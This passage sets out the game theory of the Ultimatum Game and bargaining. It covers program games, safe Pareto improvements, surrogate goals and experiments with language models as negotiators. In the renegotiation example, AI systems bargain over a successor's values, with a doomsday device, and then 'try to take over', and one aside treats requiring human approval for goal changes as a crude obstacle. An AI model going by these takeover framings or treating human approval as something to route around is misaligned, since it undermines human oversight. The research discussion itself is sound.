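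Another commenter doubts that probabilities improve on a firm threshold. Both make $5 the proposer's best offer, but the probabilistic version gives an optimistic proposer a reason to offer less. Offering $4 costs her the $5 she could have had if the responder has a firm threshold of $5, but only two cents on average if he accepts $4 with a probability of 83%. If she wrongly thinks that he accepts 85% of the time, she expects to gain ten cents by offering $4. The responder can make the penalty larger, but then he loses more whenever the disagreement is honest.

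The same commenter raises the problem of who commits first. Suppose the proposer answers the announcement by saying that she fixed her offer at $2 before she heard who the responder was. Following the rule now earns the responder $1.25 on average, while accepting earns him $2. Defenders of the rule say he should follow it anyway, since a responder who makes exceptions for fixed offers encourages people to fix their offers. But if the experimenter had forbidden her to offer more than $2, refusing would not discourage anyone from fixing offers, and he should accept. He has to work out which situation he is in, and a proposer who wants him to accept $2 has a reason to pretend she wasn't allowed to offer more.

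### When too many responders are lenient

One responder's probabilities can also fail because of how other responders behave. Suppose most of them accept an offer of $3 with a probability of 70%, just under the limit of 71.4%. A proposer who makes that offer to them averages 0.7 × $7 = $4.90, which is less than the $5 she would get from an equal split. But a fraction d of responders are lenient and accept $3 with a probability of 90%, which gives her $6.30. If she can't tell which kind she is facing, offering $3 earns her

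4.90 × (1 − d) + 6.30 × d = 4.90 + 1.40 × d

This is more than $5 when d is greater than 0.10 / 1.40, or one in fourteen. If slightly more than 7% of responders are lenient, she therefore does best to offer everyone less than half, including the people whose rejection probabilities would have deterred her if she had known who they were. If the lenient responders always accept $3, the threshold falls to one in twenty-one.

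The others can restore the incentive to offer $5 by refusing low offers more often. If they accept $3 only 60% of the time, a proposer averages $4.20 from them, and offering $3 earns her more than offering $5 only if more than about 38% of responders are lenient. But these stricter responders then average $1.80 instead of $2.10 when offered $3, and some of those offers will come from proposers who honestly think $3 is fair. The less a proposer knows about individual responders, the more money the stricter ones have to waste to protect an equal split. If she could predict each responder perfectly, the lenient ones would get low offers and the others would still get $5.

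The farmers and students in Henrich's experiment did not follow Yudkowsky's rule with half as the fair share. The farmers accepted offers of $4 more often than the rule prescribes (96% of the time instead of 83%) and offers of $3 much less often (52% instead of 71%). The students accepted offers of both $3 and $2 more often than the rule prescribes.

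## Programs that commit before they bargain

A vow to accept only $99 helps the responder if the proposer learns of it before making an offer. But both players may be able to bind themselves without immediately seeing each other's commitments. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify the other's commitment, so both may lock in 60% before either discovers that their demands are incompatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, published the agenda in April 2026.

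### Two demands made blind

In a simple model of this, Ann and Bob play the $100 game, and each chooses to be a hardliner (hard) or a compromiser (soft) without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Bob's.

| | Bob hard | Bob soft |
|---|---|---|
| Ann hard | 0, 0 | 99, 1 |
| Ann soft | 1, 99 | 50, 50 |

Two equilibria pair a hard player with a soft one. In a third, both players choose at random. Ann is willing to randomise only if her two policies earn the same on average. If Bob is hard with probability p, being hard earns her 99 × (1 − p) and being soft earns her p + 50 × (1 − p). These are equal when p = 0.98, and the same calculation applies to Bob. So each is hard 98% of the time, they fail to agree about 96% of the time, and each earns $1.98 on average from a pot of $100.

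Suppose a hard player instead demands $60, leaving $40 for a soft player. A hard player earns an average of 60 × (1 − p) and a soft player earns an average of 40p + 50 × (1 − p), which are equal when p = 0.2. The players then fail to agree only 4% of the time and earn an average of $48 each. For any hard demand D between $50 and $100, the same calculation gives p = (D − 50) / 50.

| Hard demand | Soft player's share against it | Chance that each is hard | Chance of no deal | Average for each |
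|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | 20% | 4% | $48.00 |
| $75 | $25 | 50% | 25% | $37.50 |
| $90 | $10 | 80% | 64% | $18.00 |
| $99 | $1 | 98% | 96% | $1.98 |

Larger demands cause more conflict because they leave a player with less to lose and more to gain by standing firm. If she gives way to a demand for $99, she gets only $1, but standing firm gains her $49 if the other player turns out to be soft. With demands of $60, giving way gets her $40, and standing firm gains her at most $10.

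The model takes the size of the hard demand as given, so it can't explain why players would demand $60 rather than $99. It also has three equilibria, and only the mixed one wastes any money.

### Programs that read each other

The players might avoid a clash if each commitment could depend on the other. In a program game, each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other before it acts. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) credits R. Preston McAfee with an early example from 1984. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else, because the other's program would then defect.

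We can write a similar program for dividing $100 in Nash's demand game. Pick any number k from 0 to 100.

```
If the other program is a copy of this one:
    as Ann, demand k dollars
    as Bob, demand 100 - k dollars
Otherwise:
    demand 100 dollars
```

If both submit this program, Ann gets k dollars and Bob gets the rest. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program demands the whole pot, so he gets nothing whatever his program does. Ann likewise gets nothing if she switches. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the split is an equilibrium for every k. In the Ultimatum Game, the program would, as proposer, offer k to a copy of itself and nothing to any other program. As responder, it would accept k from a copy and refuse every offer from any other program.

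This is a case of a more general result, a folk theorem. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) traces it to Tennenholtz in 2004 and Kalai and colleagues in 2010, among others. Players who can make such commitments can reach, in equilibrium, any possible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could guarantee themselves alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such commitments make mutual cooperation possible in equilibrium, and both players prefer it to mutual defection. In the demand game, neither player can guarantee herself any money, since the other might demand the whole pot, so the theorem allows every split. It also allows waste, as when two copies of a program each demand $30 and leave $40 unclaimed.

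So mutual transparency again allows many equilibria, as thresholds did in the original game. These include the splits that backward induction ruled out, because a program committed to refusing $2 will refuse it.

The players still have to settle on the same k. If Ann submits the program with k = 60 and Bob submits the one with k = 40, the programs aren't copies of each other, so both programs demand $100 and both players get nothing. The same happens if Ann submits k = 45 and Bob submits k = 55, although each has asked for less than half.

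A program can also react to what the other program would do, instead of comparing text. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this may not help either. In their example, two AI assistants choose a time for their principals to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the principals don't meet and both get 0. Each principal has to choose a program without knowing which one the other will submit. Suppose each thinks the other will probably submit a program that insists on its own favourite slot but gives way to a program that never yields. The best reply is then a program that never yields, so both principals submit one and the meeting doesn't happen, even though the programs can read each other perfectly.

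### Three ways to avoid a clash

DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, considers three ways highly capable agents might get around this and argues that each can fail.

Bob could avoid making a demand that clashes with Ann's by waiting to see her program before he chooses his own. But if Ann's program can detect that he looked, she has a reason to make it demand more from him. Someone who looks probably wants to adapt to what he sees, which suggests he will concede. Suppose her program demands $99 if Bob has looked, and otherwise either $40 or $60. If he looks, he gets $1. If he doesn't look, he can demand $40 and be sure of getting it, or demand $60 and get it only if Ann demands $40. If he thinks the chance that she demands $40 is above two thirds, he does best to demand $60 without looking. If Ann reasons about him in the same way, both demand $60.

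Bob could instead commit blind to a program that demands $60 but backs down and asks for less if this clashes with Ann's demand. Ann then has a reason to make her program demand $99 from any program that backs down. If Bob expects this, he may prefer a program that holds firm, even though it risks a clash.

The remaining way needs no communication. Suppose Ann and Bob reason so similarly that each can treat their own choice as settling the other's. Ann knows that if she demands $60, Bob will too, and they will get nothing. If their positions are also identical, the most each can get is $50, so this would select the equal split. But DiGiovanni doubts that bargainers will be similar enough. Two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still start with different evidence, notice different evidence about each other, model the situation differently, or use different shortcuts where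 the theory is too hard to apply exactly. A proposer and a responder also aren't in identical positions, so even perfect copies would have to decide how much that difference matters.

DiGiovanni argues that an agent who tries to avoid a clash gives the other a reason to demand more, so some agents will choose not to try. How many would make that choice depends on what they believe about each other, so DiGiovanni leaves the number open and doesn't claim that clashes are inevitable or that risking one is always rational.

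### Whether to assume an equilibrium

DiGiovanni also concludes that we shouldn't assume such agents will play a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium requires the players to guess correctly about each other, which is hard when there are so many possible conditional commitments. And if looking at the other player's program makes that player demand more, each has a reason not to look, even though looking would help them guess correctly.

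One reply is that rational agents can learn from each other's past behaviour, and some theorems show rational learning leading to equilibrium. DiGiovanni answers that past behaviour is a poor guide here. Bob made his earlier decisions against other people, probably for lower stakes, and has revised his views since. Ann can extrapolate from his record in several reasonable ways that give different predictions.

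Another reply is that Ann can predict Bob by asking what she would do in his place. DiGiovanni quotes a 1984 objection by the economist David Pearce that this assumes Bob has only one rational choice. If several are reasonable, Ann may imagine one while Bob makes another. DiGiovanni expects rational agents to fall into clusters and to predict each other well only within a cluster.

Finally, DiGiovanni denies that people in fact play equilibria, noting that they often depart from equilibrium even in simple games. Binmore and Swierzbinski would disagree, since they think experienced players in most games drift towards one. But their players learn over many rounds, whereas two agents who each lock in a single program get no practice. The objection to equilibrium therefore seems stronger for rare, important negotiations than for routine ones.

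If we drop the assumption, we have to ask what each player believes. The calculation for hard and soft players still helps, because it gives the belief at which a player should switch from one to the other. When a hard player demands $99, Ann earns more by being hard if she thinks the chance that Bob is soft is above 2%. When a hard player demands $60, she has to think the chance is above 80%. If both players put the chance between 2% and 80%, they will therefore clash when the demand is $99 but not when it is $60.

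### Making failure cheaper

Suppose someone proposes that Ann and Bob skip the contest over $99 and take $50 each. If Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob will be soft, she expects $59.40 from being hard, so she rejects the proposal. Bob may think the same about her. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that even a player who doesn't expect the other to be soft has a reason to claim to expect it. To agree that a deal is an improvement, the players would first have to agree on what would happen without it.

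A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2022 for situations where people send delegates to play a game and can't assign probabilities to what the delegates will do. The change is meant to reduce the harm when bargaining fails. It is supposed to leave each side demanding exactly what it would have demanded anyway, and it doesn't choose the split.

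DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two parties who would go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each party the same chance of getting the territory as it would have of winning the war. Both would then avoid the war's destruction.

An older version protects the target of a threat. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017. An agent gives its successor an additional goal, called a surrogate goal, that the agent itself doesn't value. The successor concedes to threats against this goal as readily as to threats against its original goals. If threats against the surrogate goal are slightly easier to carry out, an extortionist will make those instead. The extortionist gets about as much as before, but if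 the successor refuses, carrying out the threat destroys nothing the original agent valued.

DiGiovanni and colleagues use renegotiation programs to build safe Pareto improvements into program games. Ann starts with the program she would have used anyway, her default, and adds a check for whether Bob's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, her program follows the default, and if it does, her program computes the result of the two defaults playing each other. When that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. When the proposals differ, they follow their defaults.

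In the agenda's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands an equal share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. These demands are incompatible, so by default the device goes off. With renegotiation programs, the systems make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then tries to take over without the device.

Unlike a program that backs down, a renegotiation program need not invite larger demands, as DiGiovanni explains. Ann's program renegotiates only if Bob's makes the same demands that it would have made against her default. If Bob demands more because she is willing to renegotiate, he loses the improvement from renegotiating. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player does at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one, provided she is certain that nobody will punish her for using it.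 The proof doesn't show that she does strictly better, so they also assume that indifferent players choose to renegotiate.

### The guaranteed minimum on a plain pot

Both programs have to propose the same improvement, so the original disagreement could recur over which one to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It is mild when there is an obvious candidate, such as the same contest without the doomsday device. When Ann and Bob's demands for $100 clash, however, they each get $0, with no side effects to remove, and every split of the pot is an improvement on that. If each proposes a split that gives them $60, their demands clash again.

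DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and if the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. They prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both players at least what each would get in their own worst efficient outcome.

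In the scheduling example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and the least either principal gets from them is 1. After a clash, the first assistant accepts any outcome that gives the second principal exactly 1 and its own principal at least 1. The second assistant does the reverse. Only an outcome of 1 each satisfies both, so the principals meet in slot 3. Neither assistant has offered the other principal more than that principal's worst efficient outcome, so neither has encouraged the other to hold out.

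With a plain pot, the efficient outcomes include $100 for Ann and nothing for Bob, and the reverse, so each player's worst efficient outcome is $0. If they follow the same steps after a clash, Ann accepts any outcome that gives Bob exactly $0, and Bob accepts any outcome that gives Ann exactly $0. The only overlap is $0 each, which is what they already had, so the theorem is still true but guarantees them no gain.

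Players might do better than the guarantee, for example if both happen to announce sets that include the equal split. But Macé and colleagues report in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that the bound is tight, meaning that for some beliefs that satisfy the assumptions, players have no incentive to guarantee each other anything more.

The guarantee becomes valuable if something outside the theory narrows the range of splits. Suppose a law forbids either player to take more than $60. Every efficient split then gives each player at least $40, so after a clash they get $40 each and waste $20 instead of $100. If the law allowed up to $99, they would get only $1 each. The size of the guarantee therefore depends on who sets the limit and how strict it is.

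### Larger demands when failure is cheap

An improvement is safe only if players keep their original strategies, and they may not if they expect a clash to hurt them less. In the earlier example, hard players demand $60. If a clash now leaves each player with $40, being hard and being soft both earn $40 against a hard opponent. Against a soft one, being hard earns $60 and being soft earns $50. So neither Ann nor Bob can lose by being hard. If both are always hard, each gets $40, which is less than the $48 they averaged when a clash left them with nothing.

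A smaller cushion has a smaller effect in the same direction. If a clash leaves them with $20 each, then in the mixed equilibrium each is hard a third of the time instead of a fifth. They clash 11% of the time instead of 4%, and the average payoff falls to $46.67. If each were still hard only a fifth of the time, the full $40 cushion would raise the average to $49.60.

DiGiovanni compares this danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The agenda discusses two conditions that an agent might have to meet before others would join it in a safe Pareto improvement. Under participation independence, its demands are the same as if the other side hadn't taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, they are the same as if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it violates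 the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would refuse to take part. The hard players with a $40 cushion are in this position.

Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary. The agenda also lists as gaps the theorem's assumptions that agents commit independently and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to programs it never encountered. Another gap is that the algorithm behind the guaranteed minimum offers its fallback to any program that renegotiates in this way, even one that bargains harder because of the offer. DiGiovanni thinks that making the offer conditional would fix this but hasn't confirmed it formally. In practice, developers or early AI systems might also make crude commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements later, for instance by forbidding any change of goals without human approval,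 even when no human can be reached.

### Selling the loss to an outsider

Another approach tries to change the payoffs without changing the incentives. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study token games, in which the players announce moves that have no effect in themselves. The players commit beforehand to turn each pair of announcements into real actions. If every payoff in the token game is the original payoff multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, with one number and one constant for each player, the two games have the same strategic structure, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that people would play them the same way. So if every outcome of the token game is at least as good for everyone as the corresponding original outcome, and some are better, the players have a safe Pareto improvement.

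No such token game exists for hard and soft players. Ann's payoffs from the three kinds of deal are $99, $50 and $1. Each deal uses up the whole pot, so changing her payoff would leave her or Bob worse off, which a safe improvement can't do. All three payoffs must therefore stay the same. If multiplying by m and adding b leaves both 99 and 1 unchanged, m must be 1 and b must be 0, so her payoff from a clash also stays at $0. The conditions that Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove in their 2026 paper imply that letting the players destroy money or pay each other doesn't help.

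Ann and Bob do find a solution if an outsider is willing to bet. They announce "hard" or "soft" as tokens and commit to dividing the real pot whatever they announce. If both announce "hard", they give the whole $100 to someone who bought the right to it in advance, so they keep nothing, as in the original game. For any other pair of announcements, they take the shares they would have had in the original game.

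In the mixed equilibrium with demands of $99, the players clash 96.04% of the time, so the right is worth $96.04 on average. If the buyer pays that much and the players split it equally, each gets $48.02 on top of the usual $1.98, for an average of exactly $50. With demands of $60, the right is worth $4, and the extra $2 each again brings the average to $50. Unlike a payment made only after a clash, the price gives neither player a reason to be hard more often, because they receive it whatever they announce.

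For this to work, neither player may make other commitments before the sale, since a player could use them to raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must not be able to influence the announcements. The players also have to ignore the price, which reveals how likely the buyer thinks a clash is, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest keeping it in escrow until the game has been played. Finally, someone must be willing to estimate the probability that two strangers will clash.

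Ann and Bob still compete over the split. With demands of $99, if Ann announces "hard" and Bob announces "soft", she ends up with $147.02 and he ends up with $49.02, so each would still prefer to be the one announcing "hard".

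## Trained agents and language models that bargain

The programs Ann and Bob submitted followed rules that someone had written out. Developers usually train artificial agents instead, and two companies might train their negotiating agents separately and let them meet only afterwards. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested this situation with small neural networks. It focused on bargaining problems, whereas most earlier research on cooperation between learning agents had used games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which have only one obvious way to cooperate.

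### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

In one of their games, Ann and Bob each choose a concert. If both choose Bach, Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose different concerts, they get nothing. Bach gives the larger total, and Stravinsky is better for whoever is worse off. A fair coin toss between the two gives Ann 3 and Bob 1.5 on average. This maximizes the product of their gains, so it is Nash's bargaining solution. Each answer follows a reasonable principle, so two careful developers could easily choose different ones.

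Stastny and colleagues built such a principle into some of their agents as a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome for both players together. These agents learn to cooperate in the way that scores highest and punish an opponent who departs from it. Other agents had no built-in principle and used a learning method that takes account of how the opponent is learning. When these other agents trained in pairs on the concert game, every pair learned to cooperate, but some settled on one concert and some on the other. Agents from different pairs often failed to meet when they were then matched with each other, though they cooperated without trouble in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

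In a second game, two agents collect two kinds of coin on a grid. They can collect a shared coin only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them than to the other. Each agent can also collect some coins alone. One welfare function, the total payoff, is highest when the agents collect only shared coins, while another, which penalises inequality, is highest when the agent who gains less also takes some coins alone. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents from 0, a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, the best possible result under one of the two welfare functions.

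| First agent's welfare function | Second agent: largest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different welfare functions scored 0.12 under one assignment of the functions and 0.92 when the functions were swapped, probably because only the first assignment makes their claims incompatible. In that case, the agent that gains more from the shared coins wants to collect only those, while the other wants extra coins to make up the difference. The first agent treats this as cheating and punishes it. When the functions are swapped, the better-off agent would allow the other some extra coins, but the other doesn't try to take them.

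The paper calls the "either" agents norm-adaptive. Each starts with one welfare function. If its opponent doesn't cooperate as expected, the agent checks whether the opponent is following the other function. If so, it picks again at random from the functions it accepts, and it punishes only behaviour that fits neither. Making one agent in the worst pair adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was changed.

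### The price of being flexible

An adaptive agent can lose out to an inflexible one. If the adaptive agent accepts either of two welfare functions and its opponent accepts only the one that penalises inequality, they end up with less inequality, even if the adaptive agent's owner preferred the other function.

Stastny and colleagues prove that this problem is not specific to their algorithm. Suppose Ann's agent plays its part in an equilibrium where both always choose Bach, and Bob's plays its part in one where both always choose Stravinsky. Ann can get at most 2 per round against Bob's policy, since otherwise she would want to leave the Stravinsky equilibrium. For the same reason, Bob can get at most 1 against Ann's policy. They therefore average at most 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob, and either equilibrium would give one of them more and the other no less. An agent that reached efficient outcomes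 against both kinds of opponent would have to use a policy that is no longer part of an equilibrium, which lets opponents exploit it.

These experiments used hand-picked welfare functions and simple games in which each agent knew the other's rewards. They show that separately trained agents can fail to cooperate even when each would cooperate with a partner trained like itself, but not how often developers would choose incompatible principles.

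### Language models as proposers and responders

A large language model is trained to continue text from a large collection of human writing, which includes many descriptions of the Ultimatum Game. When a model offers half the pot, the offer may reflect a prediction that the responder would refuse less, a norm repeated from the training text, or the wording of the prompt. The offer alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

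In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Gemma-7B, a small Google model, play both roles with pots of 2 to 10 units, repeating each version 100 times. Some prompts gave the players no identity, and others told the model to play as a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly. With named players, average offers were between 46% and 48% of the pot, compared with about 40% for people. As responder, the model accepted almost any positive offer. The names changed the results only slightly.

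If the model's payoff is only money, these two strategies don't form an equilibrium, because the proposer could offer less. Corazzini and colleagues explain the combination by fitting Fehr and Schmidt's formula. They estimate the model's dislike of being ahead at 0.54 and of being behind at 0.45, whereas people usually mind being behind more. A proposer whose dislike of being ahead is above one half prefers an equal split even if the responder would accept less. But this estimate comes from the offers, so it mostly restates them. The estimate for being behind is also hard to reconcile with the responder's behaviour, because under the formula someone who accepts $1 out of $10 can't have a dislike of being behind above one eighth.

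Comparing two other studies also suggests that the possibility of refusal has little effect on how much a model gives. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B played the Dictator Game, in which the other player can't refuse, and gave away 46.4% on average. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that the same model offered 47% in the Ultimatum Game. People give about 28% in the first game and offer about 40% in the second, so the possibility of refusal seems to raise their giving by about twelve points but barely change the model's. However, the two studies worded their prompts differently, which could hide a real effect.

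### When refusing pays forty points

Bin Tareaf tested twelve small models that anyone can download, with a pot of 100 points. Mean offers ranged from 20 to 60 points. Seven models offered between 47 and 51, and only Qwen2.5-14B matched the human mean of 40.

To test whether the responders were working out their answers or repeating a familiar one, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that a responder who refused got 40 points. A player who wants points should then refuse anything below 40, but one who follows the human habit of refusing less than about a third of the pot would still accept 33 or 37. The models answered nine fixed offers from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each, under both the original and the changed payoffs.

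Only R1-Distill, the one model of the twelve trained specifically to reason, put its threshold in the right place. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two others moved their thresholds in the right direction but not to the right place, two moved them the wrong way, and three didn't move them. Three had no clear threshold under the new rules. The last, Qwen3-32B, acquired a threshold, but at the human level. The table shows how five of the models behaved.

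| Model | Mean offer | Highest offer refused, ordinary rules | Highest offer refused when refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | Accepts everything | Accepts everything |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40 | 33 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49 | No clear threshold | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 25 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 | 50 | 45 |

The model whose offers matched the human average became more willing to accept low offers when it had more to gain by refusing. Its resemblance to people in the ordinary game is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in a slightly different one. Qwen3-32B comes closest to following a memorised norm, since it accepted offers of 33 and 37 points when refusing would have given it 40.

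Some models didn't play well against themselves. Qwen3-8B offered 22 points on average, though as responder it would have accepted 10. Gemma-2 also offered about 22, but as responder it refused almost every offer, including those it would have gained most by accepting. If points are the payoffs, neither pair of strategies is an equilibrium, so we can't treat these splits as equilibria that the models selected.

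The R1-Distill result gives some support to the idea that better reasoning makes models follow payoffs, but it comes from a single small model that completed only part of the study. Bin Tareaf ran all twelve models on one consumer graphics card and turned off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models. The most capable commercial models might follow payoffs much more closely. If they did, they would accept every positive offer in the ordinary game, unless they had a reason to refuse that the points don't represent.

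### One word in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues changed a single word in the Dictator Game prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave away 49.1% on average when told it was a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when told it was a "selfish" one. By default it gave away 46.4%, close to what it gave when told it was generous.

The researchers then looked inside the model for the source of this difference. They recorded its internal activity under both prompts and used a second network to break that activity down into simpler features. Copying features from one prompt's activity into the other's changed how much the model gave. The features with the largest effect were also active when the model solved problems in several steps. Replacing them under the generous prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a random set of the same size.

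Finally, they combined these differences into one adjustment that they could add to or subtract from the model's activity, without mentioning generosity in the prompt. They derived the adjustment from the Dictator Game, but it also worked in the Ultimatum Game. Adding it raised both the model's offers and the smallest offers it would accept, and subtracting it lowered both. A developer who made the same adjustment to two copies of the model could therefore partly select the split by pushing both sides towards a more equal or a less equal one.

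In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested refused more unfair offers after prompts that induced sadness or disgust, as people do in psychology experiments. The paper suggests that descriptions of those experiments in the training data may explain the result. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes several studies in which models rejected low offers unless instructed to behave as purely rational maximisers, though the results varied with the model and the prompt.

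Experimenters sometimes make imitation easier by naming the game. The responder's prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) has "Ultimatum Game" in its heading and describes the task as an economic experiment of that name. A model trained on text about the Cologne experiment and its successors can reproduce how people behaved without considering the tokens at stake. Human players also bring norms from outside the laboratory, as Binmore and Swierzbinski argue, but few of them have read much research on the game.

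### Bargaining over several rounds

Models that can make counteroffers have more chances to reason about each other. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1 and its mini version, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In one game, a seller with a cost of 40 bargained with a buyer who valued the item at 60. Each model played 120 games in each role, 20 against each of the six models.

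The models differed in how they divided the gain of 20. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and poorly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both. In a version of the Ultimatum Game with several rounds of talk, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 as proposer against GPT-4.1 mini. The paper doesn't state the size of the pot, so we can't convert this average into a share.

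In games where a model played against itself, sellers got more of the gain when it was small, and buyers got more when it was large. The advantage switched at a gain of about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither a rule that always split the gain equally nor one that always gave the seller the same fraction would produce this pattern.

Ríos and colleagues attribute part of the result to anchoring, the tendency of a first number to influence later ones. In another hundred games, sellers' costs varied from 20 to 40 and buyers' valuations from 60 to 80. The opening price strongly predicted the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the researchers measured both prices relative to the same cost and valuation, so the two figures would tend to move together even if the opening price had no influence.

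Opening prices also clustered at round numbers, especially 50. The number 50 may be a focal point in Schelling's sense, but it could equally be a sensible estimate, because it lies halfway between the average cost and the average valuation.

The paper describes the models as occupying different "strategic equilibria", but its experiments compare average payoffs and don't test whether a model could have earned more by bargaining differently. They do show that the split depended on which models played each other, even though the rules and payoffs were the same. The study had no human players, so we can't tell which model bargained most like a person.

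### People, models and a calculating trader

For *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paid 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players took turns proposing a trade, for nine turns in all, and the other two each decided whether to accept. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models, either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to groups of Bayesian agents.

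A Bayesian agent is a program that estimates the other players' values from the trades they accept and refuse. It assumes that they will accept any trade that benefits them, and it proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. A proposer in the Ultimatum Game who uses backward induction reasons the same way when she is unsure what a deal is worth to the responder.

Groups of Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80% of the maximum total gain, depending on the number of colours. In the games with three colours, people achieved 59% and the best language models 62%. People and models reached these similar totals in different ways. People proposed trades that looked fairer, but other players refused them more often. GPT-4o proposed trades that gave away more of the gain, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them.

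In the chip game, unlike the Ultimatum Game, better trading increases the total. Similar totals can be divided differently, and Qian and colleagues warn against judging agents by totals alone. They tested the three kinds of player in separate groups, so the results don't show how a person would fare against GPT-4o. The Bayesian agents assumed that responders would accept any beneficial trade, which was correct in their own groups because the other Bayesian agents did. The assumption might fail against people who turn down trades they consider unfair. A model that concedes a lot to its own copies might concede just as much to someone who offers nothing in return.

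### What people expect of a model that acts for them

Suppose Bob lets a language model answer offers for him. Whether its refusals protect him depends partly on whether other people accept that a machine may refuse. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked representative samples of adults in Britain and the United States to rate how socially appropriate various offers and refusals were, on a scale from −1 to 1. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer. This made the task a coordination game, in which each person's best answer was the one they expected to be most common.

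In the British study, 1,153 participants rated how appropriate different ways of dividing £10 were in the Dictator Game. They rated an equal split the most appropriate, whether a person or a model acting for that person chose it. But for eight of the eleven possible splits, they rated the model's choice lower than the person's. The largest difference, about 0.21, was for giving the other player £4.

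In the American study, 1,505 participants rated how appropriate it was to refuse offers in the Ultimatum Game. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between a person refusing an offer and a model refusing it on someone's behalf. They considered it more appropriate to refuse an offer above half if it came from a model than if it came from a person, with a difference of 0.15 for an offer of 8 out of 10. For offers of half or less, there was no significant difference. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people object to a model giving away too much of its owner's money.

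The equal split therefore seems to remain a focal point when people delegate to models, at least in these two countries. But participants rated behaviour and didn't bargain. Niszczota and Antoniou cite experiments in which people played against AI systems and rejected low offers from them more often than from people. Ratings of what is appropriate may thus be a poor guide to the lowest offers people would accept from a model.

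### Prediction without commitment

Models in these bargaining experiments cannot prove to the other side which offers they will refuse. A model can write that it will accept nothing below $5 and then accept $2. The experiments show how particular models respond to particular prompts, but not what split would result if the same models could make binding commitments, because such a commitment, if credible, can give almost the whole pot to either side.

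Open models already provide one ingredient of commitment, however, because anyone can download and run them. A proposer who knew that the responder was Qwen3-8B with a standard prompt could repeat Bin Tareaf's test, find that it accepts 10 points out of 100, and offer no more than that. The responder's owner could also benefit from being predictable, by using a model that reliably refuses everything below 50. But the proposer would have to know that the owner hadn't changed the prompt, added another instruction or kept the right to overrule the model, and publishing the model doesn't establish any of that.

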